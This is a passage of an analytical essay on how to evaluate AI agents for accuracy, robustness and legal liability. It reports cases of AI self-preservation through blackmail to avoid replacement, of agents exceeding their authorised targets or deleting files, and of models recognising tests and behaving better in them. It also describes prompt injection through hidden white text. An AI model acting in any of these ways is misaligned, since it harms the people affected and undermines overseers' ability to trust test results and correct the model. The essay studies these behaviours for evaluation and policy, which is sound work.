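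*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalises a wrong answer more than a refusal to answer. In the current version, models answer 3,000 questions from memory on subjects such as law, health and business. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures guessing, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are false.

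In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol guessed on 59% and 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

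The published scores allow a rough calculation of what three of these models do with 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |

(The last row doesn't add up to 100 because of rounding.)

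Claude Opus 5.5 answers the most questions correctly but also makes the most false statements. It is the best choice if the harm from a wrong answer is half the benefit of a right one. If the harm and benefit are equal, Gemini 4 Carbon is best, and if the harm is more than about four times the benefit, Gemini 4 Argon is. Falsely reporting a criminal record surely harms an applicant more than four times as much as a correct line in a summary helps the recruiter.

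An agent that never answers makes no false statements, so the evaluator should always report the guessing rate alongside the share of right answers.

These figures don't predict how often an agent will invent convictions when it summarises a CV, because the agent is given the source. A better test would use several thousand CVs with deliberate gaps and count how often the agent invents details to fill them. Artificial Analysis describes a closer test, of legal work, which checks each document against its sources and gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination. Under the GDPR, the results of the CV test would help show whether a firm had taken every reasonable step, especially if the firm repeated the test with a source check switched on.

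### A formula for "appropriate"

Somebody still has to decide what score is good enough. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose a formula for robustness that a company can build into the software that tests each new version of its system:

*T* = max(*F*, *B* − *d*)

*T* is the threshold the system must reach. *B* is the level the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and *d* is the largest drop below *B* that the provider will tolerate. *F* is a floor taken from the state of the art, such as a published benchmark or, once there is one, a harmonised standard. The software checks that the measured score is at least *T* and that the declared *T* is at least *F*.

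Suppose the maker of the office agent claims that it ignores 96% of instructions hidden in web pages. The maker allows a drop of three percentage points, to 93%, and sets a floor of 90%. The threshold is the higher of the two, 93%. After a change of model, the agent ignores 188 of 200 hidden instructions, or 94%, so it passes.

The pass is weaker than it looks, because a 95% confidence interval for 188 out of 200 runs from about 90% to 96%. The true rate could easily be below 93%, and the formula doesn't account for this. The formula also lets a maker pass a worse agent by claiming less. If the maker had claimed only 92%, the threshold would have been 90%. Having to declare its figures to customers gives a maker some reason not to claim too little, but the floor has to be the main safeguard against low claims.

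Paul and Nandy accept that the floor and the tolerated drop currently rest on expert judgement. Tamponi and colleagues would make the tolerated drop smaller where the risks are higher. This is sensible, but it doesn't produce a number either. Somebody also has to choose the 200 web pages, and an easy set would make any threshold meaningless. The formula's main advantage is that the provider writes down each number and its source, so an authority can object to the 90% floor instead of arguing about the word "appropriate".

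Automatic testing also helps with the duty to perform consistently. Paul and Nandy tried their method on an advice chatbot that draws on a collection of 84,000 documents, which its developers rebuilt regularly. Over six weeks, the share of false answers to a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. Nobody had changed the model in that time, so testing only new models would have missed the increase.

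### The careful and competent human

A human standard would avoid some of the arbitrariness. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopts one for self-driving vehicles. The government must write safety principles, and one permitted aim is that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It also draws on a phrase that British courts have used for decades when judging dangerous and careless driving.

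Driving is unusually well suited to comparison with a careful and competent human. Every driver has passed much the same test and follows the same rules, and police and insurers record the collisions. An evaluator could still compare a shortlist from a firm's hiring agent with one from a careful and competent recruiter. For an agent meant to do "any office task", the human comparator would change with the task, from a recruiter to an accountant, for example, and few offices count how many errors either makes.

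The comparison is also misleading when humans and agents fail differently. An agent could find more of the suitable applicants than a good recruiter but also invent criminal convictions, which a good recruiter would almost never do. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether a system should have to beat humans on one measure or on all of them. Where a system can make serious errors about individuals, it should have to beat humans on all of them, because a wrongly rejected applicant does not benefit from the agent's better average.

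Another difficulty is that when many employers use the same agent, its errors can shut a person out of a whole profession, even if it is as accurate as human recruiters. Suppose a suitable applicant applies to five employers, and each employer's recruiter has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting them. If the recruiters judge independently, all five will reject the applicant about 0.2% of the time. If all five employers instead use one agent that has the same error rate and always makes the same judgement about the applicant, all five will reject them 30% of the time.

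Some failures of AI agents have no human counterpart. An agent screening job applications can follow instructions hidden in white text on a white page, which a human recruiter would not see. Human performance is therefore a useful minimum standard for familiar tasks, but evaluators also need to list things the agent must not do.

### Whether blackmail is inaccurate

A competent employee also wouldn't use blackmail to avoid being replaced. In Anthropic's experiment *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and the company's emails showed that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, and most of them used blackmail at least some of the time. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and it knew of no such case in real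 use.

The model correctly understood the situation, including who threatened its goal and what would put pressure on him. In some runs, its written reasoning included statements that blackmail was unethical. Whether the model was accurate in the AI Act's sense depends on its designed task, so accuracy covers the blackmail only if the task was written to include limits that rule it out. An evaluator could hardly call the threat inaccurate if the task is "advance the company's interests", but the model failed completely if the task is "manage email lawfully and within company policy".

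Robustness fits a little better, because the models' conduct did get worse when conditions changed. They almost never resorted to blackmail in a control version with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals. But nothing had broken and nobody had attacked the system. The behaviour was also very consistent. If success means not blackmailing anyone, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 4% of runs, so its consistency score is (2 × 0.04 − 1)², or about 0.85 out of 1. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user did not intend.

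So the blackmail is neither kind of failure in the ordinary sense. Gardhouse and colleagues are right that the Act's performance measures fit such behaviour badly. A provider can make the measures cover it by specifying limits on conduct as well as the intended results, and then testing whether the agent stays within those limits under pressure. Obedience to the limits would then be part of what Tamponi and colleagues call "robustness of what".

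An evaluator can also test whether a failure comes from a misunderstanding. When Anthropic added explicit instructions, including one not to use personal information as leverage, blackmail fell from 96% to 37% of runs. Unclear limits therefore explain part of the behaviour, but better instructions alone won't fix a model that still breaks an explicit rule this often.

The same question arises over the deleted folder. The agent may have mistaken the folder for a duplicate, or it may have known that the files mattered and deleted them to free up space. The firm's loss is the same either way, but a better file comparison would prevent only the mistaken deletion. A maker that doesn't know which one happened can't show that it has fixed the agent, so its evaluators should keep the record of what the agent had read and planned before it acted.

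### Models that recognise tests

Relying on any of this evidence means assuming that a model behaves in use as it does in tests. That assumption is less safe if models can recognise tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to tell which of 1,000 conversations and agent records came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both were better at recognising tests of agents than tests of chatbots.

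A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it, but in the blackmail experiment Claude Opus 4 made the threat in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. This is only a correlation, because the runs were grouped by what the model itself wrote. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for a causal effect by altering models' reasoning to make them more or less aware of being tested. More awareness reduced covert rule-breaking, and less awareness increased it.

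A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly affect the results. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests, and misbehaves in 7% of those and 55% of the rest. The evaluator will record a misbehaviour rate of about 17%, but customers will see a rate of 55% because their work doesn't look like a test. Even if the provider reports the test result honestly, it will understate how often its product misbehaves.

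If a model behaves better in tests than in use, laboratory tests alone are weak evidence of consistent performance. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the tests and cleaned up the exhaust only then. Volkswagen did this deliberately, whereas a model may learn to behave better in tests without anyone intending it. Intent matters for blame, but in both cases the test results don't describe how the product behaves in ordinary use.

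An evaluator can make tests harder to recognise by building them from customers' real tasks, with the customers' consent, and can then measure how well the model distinguishes them from ordinary work. The results are more trustworthy if the model does no better than chance. Checking whether the model mentions being tested isn't enough, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

The most convincing check is to compare the agent's error rate in testing with its rate in actual use. If the agent exceeds its permissions in one job per 10,000 in testing and eight per 10,000 when customers use it, the provider should declare the higher figure and find out why the two differ. This means monitoring the agent after sale, which the AI Act already requires of providers of high-risk systems.

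### Testing with and without a safeguard

An agent's ability to recognize tests distorts a comparison between two versions of that agent less, provided that it affects both versions equally. A claimant needs the same comparison to prove a safer design under the American risk-utility test.

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes something in 40 of 2,000 filing jobs. The evaluator then repeats the jobs but requires the agent to ask before deleting any file it did not create, and it wrongly deletes something in only 12. The rate falls from 2% to 0.6%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The safeguard prevented 70% of the wrong deletions, which also helps a claimant prove that it would more likely than not have prevented theirs.

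The evaluator should also record the safeguard's drawbacks, such as how many jobs the agent no longer finishes and how long users spend answering its requests. The people who answer must resemble real users, because a paid tester who reads every request carefully will make the safeguard look much better than it is.

Comparisons between different models are weaker evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. A claimant could argue that a design which respects its limits is clearly possible. But the two models differ in many ways, so the result doesn't identify the change that made the difference, and it doesn't prove that the change was available when OpenAI released the older model. Customers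 also normally used the older model with its safeguards on. (A rate of 0% is only as informative as the number of cases. No failures in 100 cases would still be compatible with a true rate of 3%.)

Schoen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing the same model before and after special training. For OpenAI's o3, covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model's output also more often included mentions of being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the tests. If a safeguard changes how often a model recognises a test, we can no longer assume that test recognition affects both versions equally, and the comparison loses that advantage.

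### Test records in court

A developer that runs such comparisons creates a record of failures and of ways to prevent them, both of which are useful to a claimant's lawyer. The best-known example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), about a Ford Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire after a rear-end collision. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness, and cheap remedies were available. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company is safer not testing, or testing only through its lawyers, who can try to keep the results confidential.

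Developers do have an incentive not to test, but it is weaker than the Ford case suggests. Ford got into trouble because it knew about the danger and sold the car without the remedy, but a court can treat a failure to test as negligence. The EU's state-of-the-art defence depends on what anybody could have discovered, so deliberate ignorance doesn't help there either. Good records can also win cases. A developer that found five wrong deletions in 10,000, added a recycle bin and measured the improvement has most of its defence ready.

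In the United States, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence gives companies more protection when they repair a product than when they test it for problems. A claimant generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the earlier product was defective, but the rule does not cover tests that the company ran before the accident. California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's similar rule does not apply to strict liability.

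The worry is most serious for tests that no law requires. A company must test the accuracy of a high-risk recruitment tool, but the maker of an ordinary email agent doesn't have to test whether it would blackmail somebody. If publishing the results only attracts lawsuits, fewer companies will run these tests, and other developers will learn less. Anthropic's experiment was useful to its competitors partly because Anthropic published it.

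Legislators could copy a compromise from American aviation law, which bars claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages but lets them prove the underlying facts in other ways. A similar rule could protect the analysis that a developer shares with a regulator or with other developers, while leaving its logs and raw test results open to claimants. Protecting the logs and results too would go too far, because a person whose files an agent deleted can't rerun 2,000 jobs on the same version to get that evidence.
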